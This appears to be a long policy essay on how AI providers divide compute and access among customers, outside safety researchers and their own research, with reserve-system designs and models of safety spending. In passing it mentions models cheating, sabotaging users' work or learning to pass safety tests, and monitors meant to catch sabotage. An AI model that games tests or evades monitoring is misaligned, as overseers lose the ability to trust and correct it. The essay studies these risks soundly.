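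| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |

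The matrix is most useful for matching precautions to risks. If access to a model's internals creates a risk of theft, researchers can work on machines that don't let them export the weights. If an account might stay open after a project ends, its credentials can expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues also want contracts to include safe-harbour terms for good-faith research, so their controls protect researchers as well as providers.

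The matrix is a poor guide to whether to grant access at all, for two reasons. First, it gives sending queries a high rating for bypassing safeguards, but any paying customer can already do that to a public model, so one more researcher adds almost nothing to the risk. Second, it puts fine-tuning through a provider's own interface in the same row as full control of the weights. Fine-tuning can strip out safety training, but a researcher who never receives the weights can't steal them. A provider that refused access because of these ratings would be considering the risk without the benefit, which the matrix doesn't try to measure.

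Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that thieves had stolen one of its keys to public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Its precautions for unreleased models include giving each one an animal codename and letting only the people on that evaluation see its answers (METR, 2026). A four-person university group could copy both precautions in an afternoon, but it would struggle to pay for the security staff and consultants a provider might expect before granting deeper access.

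### One research group under each rule

Suppose the university group joins the three buyers in the earlier example. It wants 50 units an hour of the best model and can pay $1 a unit.

If the provider allocates by price, the market still clears at $3 and the group gets nothing. With a grant of $150 an hour, it could buy all 50 units, but it would get only the same depth of access as other customers, because providers don't sell access to raw reasoning or internal states.

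Under a neutrality rule, the group pays the same price as any similar customer and gets the same ordinary access. A provider couldn't cut it off for an embarrassing paper while serving others who used the model in the same way. The rule wouldn't protect a jailbreak study, because a ban on jailbreaking that covers every customer is neutral. If the provider gave Apollo deeper access, the group could ask for the same, but the provider would answer that Apollo has better security and a longer record. The group would gain only if the provider had to publish the standard it was applying. Proration at a capped price would give the group more compute than the neutrality rule, about 34 of its 50 units, but no deeper access.

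Guaranteeing everybody a minimum level of access doesn't help safety researchers either. A model that is good enough for letters and leases may be a year old, but they need the newest one because nobody has found its faults yet.

Vetting can give applicants deeper access and the permissions they need, but mainly if the provider already knows them. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it began working inside the company. Apollo had spent a long time testing OpenAI's methods against scheming, and METR had already tested its monitors. These records are good evidence of competence, but a new group can't build the record it needs for access without already having access. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is more open to newcomers, but it covers only security work.

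Government restrictions can also exclude researchers because of their nationality. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's order would have barred a foreign doctoral student at an American university from using Fable, even if Anthropic had wanted to keep serving them.

### Does safety research deserve priority?

None of these rules gives safety research any special weight. The best argument for giving it some is that its benefits reach people who don't pay for it. Suppose the $8,000 experiment reveals a flaw, and fixing it is worth one cent to each of 10 million people. The fix is worth $100,000, but the group can't collect that money, and most of those who benefit will never hear about it. The group's bid for compute therefore understates what its work is worth, and the hospital's bid may too.

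Customers prefer a safer product, so providers will pay for some safety research themselves. They have much less reason to pay for work that may embarrass them, help their rivals or delay a launch, so that work has the strongest case for priority access.

The case for giving safety researchers priority is also stronger for deeper access and legal permission than for compute. If the only problem were the price of tokens, a foundation or a government could give researchers money without changing the queue. But a grant can't buy a look at a training run or a promise not to sue. Both use few of the provider's chips, so granting them takes almost nothing from other users, such as hospitals or trading firms.

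However, providers choose which outsiders scrutinise them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues firmly that METR is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, the organisation works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the details, which addressed some of these concerns. The redaction notice in METR's November report is also evidence that METR wouldn't cover for the company hosting it. Transluce's position looks more delicate, because it hopes for broader access in early 2027 and OpenAI will decide how much it gets.

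Independent assessment wouldn't solve everything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra worries that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" safety, because there are no settled methods and models may have learned to do well on the tests. If so, a trustworthy assessor's verdict is worth much less than the evidence behind it, which other researchers could dispute. Redaction would then be a more serious problem than Anthropic's account suggests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. An outside body could at least choose some of the assessors, as the Commission can in Europe, and rule on disputed redactions.

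Safety work can also make models more capable. Training from human feedback began largely as alignment research and helped turn language models into popular products. Goodfire's work for OpenAI covers debugging training runs as well as alignment, and a debugged run is likely to produce a better model. The line between safety and capability work is blurry, but a reviewer can ask whether the provider would pay for the work anyway. If so, the work may be valuable but doesn't need priority over a hospital. Providers are much less likely to pay for a study of how often a released model cheats, or of whether a company's monitors catch sabotage. Publication is a partial safeguard because it shows whether the public is getting the benefit that justified the priority. It can also give a useful training trick to every rival, so a reviewer should sometimes agree to a delay.

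The merit of research proposals is hard to judge. Peer review of the kind used to allocate supercomputer time takes months, and the provider may have replaced the model by then. Reviewers also tend to favour established researchers and familiar questions, but some of the most useful findings about models have come from outsiders trying unusual things. Bucknall and Trager would give their research interface to "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects", but someone would still have to decide which researchers and projects qualify.

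But merit matters much less than this suggests. A provider can promise not to sue or ban anyone who behaves responsibly, whatever the merit of their project, because permission isn't scarce. Deeper access depends mainly on whether researchers can keep it secure, and a provider can publish a security standard and check that they meet it. Compute is the only one of the three that projects must compete for. Small grants could go by lottery to applicants who pass a basic check, since a wasted $1,000 costs less than a careful review. Panels could then spend their time on the few projects that need a hundred times as much compute.

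## Where the compute for safety research should come from

Grants to outside researchers use few chips. Providers use far more for their own safety research, and each one divides its chips among that research, its customers and capability research (work that makes models more capable). The number of chips is fixed in any given week, so unless some are idle, a provider can do more safety research only by serving its customers less or slowing its capability research.

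### What providers spend on safety

Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety work between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is the best public figure, and it comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan points out that this estimate rests on best-effort labels for a single week. If Anthropic was training a large model that week, the safety share would look smaller than usual. Gan also calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. If nearly all of that was research, safety work took about 4% of the company's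 total compute.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure the effort spent on it. That is reasonable, since a team that reads transcripts for signs of deception may need many people and few chips. But the share can also be small because safety researchers asked for chips and didn't get them, as happened at OpenAI.

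### What became of OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never got anywhere near that much. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

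OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. It later told US senators that the promise had covered safety work across the company, not one team. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2%. OpenAI published no accounts that would settle the matter.

The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The words "to date" also tied the promise to the chips OpenAI had in July 2023. If the team had received 20% of that stock every year, the most generous reading, while OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year, the team's share of the total would have fallen to 5% after one year and about 1% after two.

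In a 2024 paper in *Science* that Gan cites, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, though a research budget covers salaries as well as compute. Gan built a model to work out who would give up the chips, which a percentage alone doesn't settle.

### Gan's model

Gan imagines one lab during an 18-month "takeoff period", which runs from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms the top human experts. The lab's compute doubles every six months. At "full speed", it puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The 50% and 45% are assumptions, and the 5% is close to an estimate based on Anthropic's figures.

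The pace of capability research is

pace = *φ* × (*x* × *K*)^*ε*

where *K* is the lab's total compute, *x* is the share that goes to capability research, *φ* is how productive the lab's current model makes that research, and *ε* is how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan assumes that *φ* rises tenfold over the period, because better models do research faster. Something like this is already happening, since Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

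Gan sets *ε* at 1/2, so halving the research share multiplies the pace by 1/√2, or about 0.71. The lab would then finish in month 22, about four months late. Without growth in compute, it would finish seven and a half months late. Growth shortens the delay because the slowed lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

The danger is that people permanently lose control of the AI. Part of the risk builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in use, and part comes with each increase in capability, however long the increase takes. Safety research reduces both parts. Half of what the lab learns from this research comes from studying models it has already deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute, so doubling safety research's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by ½ × (√2 − 1), or about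 a fifth.

In Gan's model, a regulator chooses the compute split that makes catastrophe least likely, within two limits. No stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake the lab. Customers may also lose no more than a set share of the service they would have received during the takeoff period at full speed, 11.5% in the main case. Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of the compute behind it, so cutting the customers' share of compute from 45% to 35.2% reduces that value by 1 − √(35.2/45), or 11.5%. If all 9.8 percentage points go to safety research, its share rises from 5% to 14.8%.

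### Customers or capability research

Taking chips from customers reduces their service immediately but leaves capability research on schedule. Taking chips from capability research delays every later model, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous step. The lab also spends longer at each level of capability, which prolongs the monthly risk at that level. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the added risk, so a point of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than a point taken from customers.

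Delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for more chips. Once a lab reaches the endpoint, it no longer needs the half of its compute that went to capability research. If customers can use all of those chips, their share rises from 45% to 95% when the lab finishes, so each month of delay hurts them a lot. If they can't use any, perhaps because the lab built the machines for training, their share stays at 45% and delay hurts them little.

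Gan gives the effect of each choice when safety research already has 14.8% of compute and the extra has come from customers. The table gives these effects per additional percentage point of compute. Hazard, *H*, is a running total of danger. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a probability of 75% corresponds to a hazard of 1.39.

| Where the extra point comes from | Service customers lose | Hazard removed | Hazard removed per 1% of service lost |
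|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.26% | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 2.11% | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of them | 1.18% | 0.041 | 0.035 |

If customers could use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute once it finishes, taking the extra safety compute from them sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. Below that break-even point, taking it from capability research sacrifices less.

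This test is demanding. The lab's compute doubles every six months, so after 18 months it has eight times as much, and 63.5% of that is about 11 times what customers had at the start. If Leicht is right that demand for tokens will keep outrunning supply, the answer would be well above the threshold. Oddly, under this test, the more customers will want AI later, the stronger the case for taking chips from them now.

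### From 75% to 51%

Gan takes the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and treats it as the top of a range that starts at 25%. These are the results with the 11.5% limit on lost service:

| Policy | High-risk scenario | Low-risk scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 25% |
| More safety compute from customers, at a constant share | 57.7% | 16.3% |
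| More safety compute from customers, most of it early | 51.0% | 13.8% |
| The same, with some cuts to capability research as well | 50.1% | 13.4% |

The last row assumes that customers can't use the freed chips. If they can, cutting capability research as well adds almost nothing.

If the compute for safety research comes out of what customers would otherwise use, the best schedule starts safety research with more than a third of the lab's compute and drops it back to 5% by the middle of the climb in capability. Safety knowledge gained early protects every later step. Customers also lose less early on, because the lab has fewer chips and its models are weaker, so an hour of lost service is worth less than it will be a year later.

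Even the best of these schedules leaves a 50% chance of catastrophe in the high-risk scenario. Taking compute from customers alone lowers that to 30% if they are allowed to lose 69% of their service, which is far more than under the earlier schedules. Cutting capability research too lowers it to 21% if customers can use the freed chips and 14.5% if they can't, with a delay of three to five months. Gan's model leaves out prices and revenue, so it doesn't account for the fact that a lab that gave up most of its revenue for 18 months might be unable to pay for its chips.

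### Assumptions that reverse the answer

Gan describes the numbers as the consequences of one set of judgements, not as estimates. The effect of safety research comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's view that a safer regime would cut the 75% to 40%. Gan represents that regime as a 12-month pause at the beginning. If safety research is a quarter as productive as this fit implies and the underlying danger is unchanged, the probability of catastrophe is 97.9% at full speed, and moving chips from customers lowers it only to 96.8%.

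The advice about who should pay is sturdier in some ways than the probabilities. The threshold of 63.5% stays the same whether the risk at full speed is 5% or 90%, and it barely moves if the takeoff period lasts 9 or 36 months. But other assumptions can reverse the answer, whatever customers can use later:

| Assumption | Main case | Take it from capability research if it is | Take it from customers if it is |
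|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute in capability research | 50% | above 64% | below 42% |
| *ε*, how strongly the pace responds to compute | 0.5 | below 0.31 | above 0.85 |
| Service that customers may lose | 11.5% | above 30.2% | – |
| Power of compute that sets the value of service | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The first row is the easiest to compare with real companies. Anthropic's 73% is above the 64% line, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. In 2025 the figure was at least 62%, just under the line. Both figures include free users and Anthropic's internal use, so the true research share could be lower. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024, but about half in 2025. A rule based on this line might give a different answer for the same company from one year to the next.

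The last row is a judgement about how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers, a rate nobody has measured well. Gan notes that estimates of how buyers respond to token prices suggest the value falls very fast, which would favour taking chips from capability research, but these estimates cover only the short run.

The model also treats customers as one group, so it misses differences like those in the three-buyer example. If customers' share of the provider's compute falls from 45% to 35.2%, the 1,000 units an hour in that example become about 780. As with the guaranteed minimum for students, the trading firm then buys everything that is left and the hospital gets nothing. The provider also earns more, although the policy is meant to be a sacrifice. Taking the same chips from capability research would leave the hospital with its 100 units. Gan's comparison leaves out this reason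 to take the compute from capability research, and that reason is strongest when customers already face rationing.

### An audited account and a cap

None of these rules can work unless somebody can check how a lab uses its chips. Anthropic says in its filing that it plans its compute as a whole and doesn't account for it by individual workload. The joint commitment that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't mention compute for safety research.

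The AI Futures Project has proposed a way to do the accounting. In August 2026 the group suggested minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that labs carry out openly. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, put forward a more detailed plan with two parts. Companies would regularly publish how they divide their compute, with an independent auditor checking the figures. They would then move compute out of capability research. Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an invented company:

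| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer traffic that the company trains on | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't make models more capable | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability research loses 46 points, of which customers get 32 and safety research gets no more than 7. The plan is therefore mainly a way to slow AI development, and it would ease the capacity shortage as a side effect. Customers would gain compute under this plan, whereas in Gan's main case they lose compute to safety research.

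In the website version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have a company log every job that runs on its chips, including the chip-hours, the type of chip, the person or account responsible, and the code, data or tokens involved. The company would convert the different chips to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to label each job as capability work or not. It might publish the totals every two weeks, along with its estimated error, anything the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects picked at random, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen.

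The random sample is a good idea. If a company had mislabelled 10% of its non-capability compute, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be about 45%. A reader would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's own description of the project.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. A rough check with Gan's formula suggests the estimate is plausible. Cutting the research share from 66% to 15% slows progress to √(15/66), or a little under half, of its previous pace. But if the lab's total compute doubles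 every six months, then after about 13 months the 15% share provides as much compute as the 66% share did when the cap began. To keep the slowdown going, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap or limit total compute as well.

### Telling safety work from capability work

Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. This includes training a better model, running experiments on algorithms and data, and using AI agents to help with either. They admit that they can't define the category precisely, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use compute on the permitted side to make its models much more capable.

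Under that test, the cap probably wouldn't cover a study of whether a released model sabotages its users' work. It would cover training a model to make fewer factual mistakes, because customers would find the model more useful. It would also cover some interpretability work, such as Goodfire's debugging of training runs, but not looking inside a model for hidden aims. Training from human feedback would have counted as capability work from the start.

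This broad definition makes cheating harder, because a company can't count a training run as safety research just by giving it a safety purpose. But it also discourages some of the most useful safety work. Under a 15% cap, a team that wanted to train a model to be more honest would have to compete for chips with the teams trying to make the next model more capable, and it might lose, as the Superalignment team did. A company could avoid this by reserving a fixed share of the capped compute for projects that combine safety and capabilities work, though neither proposal suggests this.

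Gan's results also suggest that it is worth a lot of effort to distinguish safety work that speeds up capability research from safety work that doesn't. In the versions of the model where it doesn't, a regulator who commits to a fixed split in advance does within 0.3 percentage points of one who knows how productive safety research will be. When it does, the fixed split can be about 6 points worse, because the delay and the lost service turn out smaller than expected and the regulator could have allowed more safety research. An auditor would therefore learn more from how much a project speeds up the next model than from how much safer it makes the current one.

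### Objections

A company can misreport its compute. Dean and Larsen list deception by executives, schemes leadership doesn't know about, and Goodharting, which means hitting the number without doing what it is supposed to measure. A lab could run its research on somebody else's chips, or describe capability work as safety work without anybody quite lying. Some providers agree to keep no record of certain customers' requests, so an auditor can't check what the chips serving those customers were doing. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company is trying to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a lab that reported 15% could be at 21%, and by Gan's formula its research would run about 18% faster than the cap is meant to allow.

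They want the reports to go through a channel where lying has consequences, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers and moving later to financial disclosures. That would help because, unlike with OpenAI's 20% pledge, a chief executive would sign the figure and so have a reason to make sure it is right.

Some critics doubt that more compute for safety would do much good. They argue that the labs plan to have AI do most of the safety research, and that any AI capable enough to solve the safety problem would be too capable to trust. This is a serious objection to relying on automated safety research, but a weaker one to giving compute to experiments that people design, or to monitoring, which also needs a lot of it. If safety research does need less compute than training, a lab that is short of good safety researchers could meet a required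 minimum share for safety by running experiments nobody needs. A cap on capability research avoids this problem, because the freed chips can go to customers.

The hardest objection to the 15% cap is that a company adopting it alone could use up its entire lead over its rivals. The cap would delay the company by about a year, and Gan sets a 12-month limit on delay because the AI Futures Project judges that a competitor would need about a year to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve itself. Anthropic has said that its compute figures would change if the industry coordinated. Gan's model can't predict what rivals would do, because it covers a single lab and represents competitors only by the 12-month limit.

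The two parts of the plan can start at different times. Publishing audited figures slows nobody down, so one company could start alone, and a regulator would need the figures before it could enforce any cap. The figures would also show customers with usage limits how much of a shortage comes from research, which they can't see now. The main competitors would have to accept the cap at about the same time, including developers in China, whose open models already trail the frontier by less than the year the cap would take.

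## Combining the rules with reserved shares

An audited account would show how a lab splits its chips between its own research and its customers. The lab can also split the customers' portion and allocate each part by a different rule, which reduces the conflict between price, verified trust, public interest and the needs of safety research. For example, it can sell most of this capacity to the highest bidders and divide the rest into reserved shares, each for one class of user and with its own priority rule. Economists call this a reserve system.

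### Ventilators and vaccines

Before Covid-19, US plans for rationing ventilators usually put all patients in a single ranking. New York's planners considered giving health workers priority but decided against it in 2015 because health workers might take every ventilator in some communities. Minnesota's planners had dropped the idea for the same reason. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) traced the problem to the single ranking. If health workers come first for only some ventilators, other patients still have a chance at the rest.

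Planners who use their design make five decisions:

1. They choose the categories, such as essential workers, hard-hit neighbourhoods and an open category for everybody.
2. They decide how many units each category gets. This is only bookkeeping, so no particular ventilator belongs to essential workers.
3. They decide who is eligible for each category and rank those people. Richmond, Virginia, counted a lack of health insurance when it ranked younger people with medical conditions for vaccines, but not when it ranked people over 65.
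4. They choose the order in which to fill the categories, which matters when someone qualifies for more than one.
5. They decide what happens to unused units. Massachusetts told hospitals to offer 80% of their antibody doses to all patients and then 20% to patients from hard-hit areas, with any leftovers going back to everyone. India doesn't allow this for government jobs reserved for Scheduled Castes (historically disadvantaged groups), even if too few members apply.

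Only eligible people should get units, no unit should sit idle while an eligible person wants it, and nobody should lose a unit in a category to someone who ranks lower in that category. If the results meet these conditions, planners can publish a cutoff for each category, which is the rank of the last person to get a unit, and applicants can check their own result against it.

More than a dozen US states and localities used reserve systems for Covid-19 vaccines. The US Energy Department also divides time on its largest supercomputers into reserved shares. According to INCITE (2024), 60% goes through the INCITE competition, 30% goes to research that fits the department's mission, and the directors of the computing centres award the other 10% at their discretion all year round.

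### Which share to fill first

Suppose a provider has 100 units. It sells 70 to the highest bidders and reserves 30 for safety researchers. Fifty researchers apply for one unit each. Twenty of them could win one at the market price, but many other customers would outbid the remaining 30 researchers.

If the provider fills the open share first, 20 researchers buy units there and the other 30 get the reserved units, so all 50 get one. If it fills the reserved share first and ranks researchers by bid, the 30 highest bidders take it, including the 20 who could have bought units in the open share. The remaining 20 researchers are then outbid in the open share. If it fills the reserved share first by lottery, on average 12 of the 20 richer researchers win a reserved unit and the other eight buy one, so 38 researchers get a unit.

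| How the provider fills the shares | Researchers who get a unit | Other customers who get a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Open share first | 50 | 50 |
| Reserved share first, by bid | 30 | 70 |
| Reserved share first, by lottery | 38 on average | 62 on average |

The reserved share is 30% in every row, so a provider that announces only the percentage has left out much of what matters.

Pathak, Persad and colleagues (2022), in *Reserve system design for allocation of scarce medical resources in a pandemic*, give an example in which 80 essential workers and 120 other patients, with similar medical scores, compete for 100 intensive care beds. The hospital reserves 20 beds for the workers. If it fills the open beds first, 52 workers get a bed. If it fills the reserved beds first, 40 do, the same number as with no reserve, because the reserved beds go to workers who would have won open ones. Pathak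 and colleagues call the first version "over-and-above" and the second a "minimum guarantee". Planners can use the first to give a group extra help and the second only to protect a group from being left out.

Charging for AI access adds a complication. If reserved units are cheaper, the 20 richer researchers would do better to skip the open sale and wait for the reserved share. If they all did this, 50 researchers would compete for 30 reserved units and 20 would get none, even though the provider filled the open share first. The provider could prevent this by limiting the reserved share to groups with small research budgets. All 50 researchers would then get a unit whichever share came first, but the provider would have to check budgets.

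Pathak and colleagues prove that filling a reserved share later never hurts its members if there are at most five categories, all based on one underlying ranking, and nobody belongs to more than one favoured group. With six categories, they found a case where a group did better when its share was filled earlier.

### Four shares at one provider

The provider with 1,000 units an hour could divide them like this. The share sizes are invented, and who should set them is a separate question.

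| Share | Units | Who is eligible | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers (open) | 750 | Anyone | The highest bidder |
| Vetted defenders | 80 | Maintainers of widely used software, water systems and similar services | Those whose flaws could harm the most people |
| Safety research | 50 | Outside researchers with small budgets who agree to publish | Winners of a lottery for small grants and a review for large ones |
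| Public minimum | 120 | The 200 students and the hospital's patient care | Patient care |

The students need only 20 units, because they use a model that takes a tenth of the compute. The hospital uses the other 100 for work such as detecting sepsis. The university research group gets the 50 units it wants. The trading firm buys all 750 open units, leaving none for the hospital's billing letters. The firm is the only original buyer that does worse than it would if everything were sold at the market price. It gets 150 fewer units, which are worth $1,200 an hour to it.

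The provider should fill the open share before the defenders' share, because large banks can afford to buy capacity and small water systems often can't. A bank would then use up the capacity it had bought before drawing on the defenders' share. The order makes no difference to the students, who would never outbid the trading firm.

A points system puts everyone in a single ranking, so it can't replace reserved shares for defenders and safety researchers. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation*, prove that a single ranking can reproduce reserved classes only if each class is contained in the next. Some people are both defenders and safety researchers, but neither group contains the other.

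People who qualify for both shares also make the order of the shares matter. Suppose each share has 10 units. Ten applicants qualify for both shares, and another 10 qualify only as researchers. If the provider fills the research share first and those who qualify for both rank higher, they take all 10 units. The other researchers get nothing, and the defenders' units go unclaimed. If the provider fills the defenders' share first, all 20 applicants get a unit. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026), a study of school places in Chile, proves more generally that filling one category first never reduces access for people who qualify only for the other. A provider could also use software to match applicants to shares so that as few units as possible go unclaimed, but refused applicants would find the result harder to check.

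### Security is a test, not a share

The defenders' share exists because fixing widely used software benefits many people, but a share is the wrong tool for keeping dangerous capabilities away from attackers. If the provider reserved 80 units of Mythos capacity for vetted users and left the rest open to anyone, attackers could buy the rest. If it offered Mythos only through those 80 units, it would turn away vetted users once the units ran out, though they pose no greater risk than the ones it served.

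Security should therefore be a condition of eligibility. Everyone who wants Mythos has to pass the same check, whether buying in the open share or drawing on a reserved one, and passing does not entitle them to a unit. If vetted users leave chips idle, the provider can use those chips to run Fable for everyone else.

Combining conditions makes eligibility harder to prove. Suppose a provider gives deeper access only to safety researchers with secure computers. A university letter can prove that someone is a researcher, and an audit can prove that an organisation's computers are secure. If the provider accepts either document, it will admit researchers with insecure computers and hedge funds with secure ones. If it requires both, it still has to know that they cover the same people and computers. Huang and Lee show that proving two facts separately may not prove the combination, so the provider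 needs evidence that connects them, such as an audit that names the research project.

It is also hard for applicants to prove that they haven't done something wrong. A certificate in security testing doesn't show that the holder has never sold stolen data, and applicants can leave out anything that looks bad. A provider that cares about an applicant's history has to get it from someone who holds the full record.

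### When demand changes

Fixed shares work badly when demand changes quickly. If a serious flaw in popular software becomes public, the defenders might need 240 units instead of 80. Vaccine planners had to adjust their shares within months. Connecticut, for example, announced a 10% over-and-above share for hard-hit communities in February 2021 and a 25% minimum guarantee the next month.

The provider could reserve a small share for emergencies, like the 10% that supercomputer directors control. Fifty extra units would raise the defenders' supply from 80 to 130. In ordinary weeks, the provider could sell those units at the batch discount. It would lose some income, and there would be a risk of favouritism because somebody has to decide quickly what counts as an emergency.

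Slower changes require regular reviews of the shares. Gan's best schedule for safety research starts high and falls as models improve, which also suggests that a permanent percentage would be a mistake. But each review gives groups a chance to lobby, and if the new sizes depend on past use, groups will waste compute to protect their share.

### Idle capacity

Researchers often leave reserved compute unused. NERSC (2024), a US Energy Department computing centre, found near the end of the first quarter that more than half of its projects had used less than 8% of their yearly allocation, and more than 20% had used none. The centre takes back half the gap between planned and actual use, so a project that planned to use 2,500 hours in the quarter but used 1,000 loses 750. The department has a similar rule for its 30% share. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*,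 projects that had used less than 10% of their time by 1 November 2026 would lose a quarter of what remained.

Taking back time works for a yearly budget, but an AI provider can't save an idle hour for later, so it has to lend the unit immediately. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers lend reserved capacity within their own organisations, according to *Amazon EC2 announces interruptible Capacity Reservations* (2025). The owner can reclaim the capacity at any time, and AWS gives the borrower two minutes' warning. An AI provider could lend idle research units to batch customers in the same way, but borrowers would need work that can be interrupted, and researchers may wait a moment to get their units back.

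Charging rules can also encourage groups to leave reserved computers idle. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a plan for sharing research computers, notes that the standard practice of charging for time reserved rather than work done rewards people for asking for too much. A small fee for booked but unused units would discourage this, though it would hurt groups whose plans change for good reasons.

Some groups can't use what they are awarded. *After the Award* (2026), which studies academic access to frontier AI, notes that sponsors may count a credit award as access even if the researchers can't activate it or can't use the account with their data. Providers should report units used as well as units awarded, and shouldn't take units back while a group is waiting for its university's approval.

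### False claims and capture

If a reserved unit costs $1 and the market price is $8, many people will falsely claim to do safety research. Huang and Lee show that a reserved class is safe from false claims only if every genuine member has some evidence that no outsider could produce. Safety research doesn't meet this condition, because anyone can write a proposal about deceptive models. They propose limiting the class to people who can prove they belong, such as groups with a named project that a university or established nonprofit vouches for. This would exclude independent researchers who lack such backing, though a provider could still let them enter the lottery for small grants.

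Honest members can also take too much. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the most research-intensive US universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time on shared national systems between 2014 and 2023. These universities also employ many of the people who need the machines, so the figures don't prove the division was unfair. But a provider that reserves a share for groups without other options should track who uses it.

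One remedy is to cap each project. DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* limits each project's request for the Frontier supercomputer to 2 million of the 20 million hours in ALCC's 30% share. Capping each project at 10% of the AI provider's research share would limit the university group to five of the 50 units an hour it wants, making large experiments impossible. INCITE takes a gentler approach and sets aside 10% of its time for researchers who earned their doctorates within the past 10 years and have never led an INCITE project.

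### Resale

The university group could buy its 50 units at $1 each and sell them to the trading firm for up to $8 each, making as much as $350 an hour. The research share would then fund the group without producing any research. Resale could also put Mythos in the hands of someone who hasn't passed the security check.

Reselling a reserved share isn't always harmful. US law makes large cable companies set aside some channels for outside programmers, and the Federal Communications Commission let those programmers resell their time, according to GPO, the government's publisher. A channel adds variety whoever uses it, but a share reserved for research serves its purpose only if someone uses it for research.

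The provider can ban resale, tie each unit to a named account, and let researchers hand back units they don't need for a refund of what they paid. A bigger refund would reward people for claiming units they never meant to use. The ban makes it harder to share units with a collaborator, and it won't stop a researcher from secretly running the trading firm's jobs. To catch that, the provider would have to audit some of the group's requests, which may contain unpublished work.

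### When the provider takes compute back

A provider could keep every reserved percentage the same and still shrink the reserved shares by moving chips from customers to its own research. In Gan's main case, the cut leaves customers about 780 of the 1,000 units, so a 5% share reserved for customers' research falls from 50 units to about 39.

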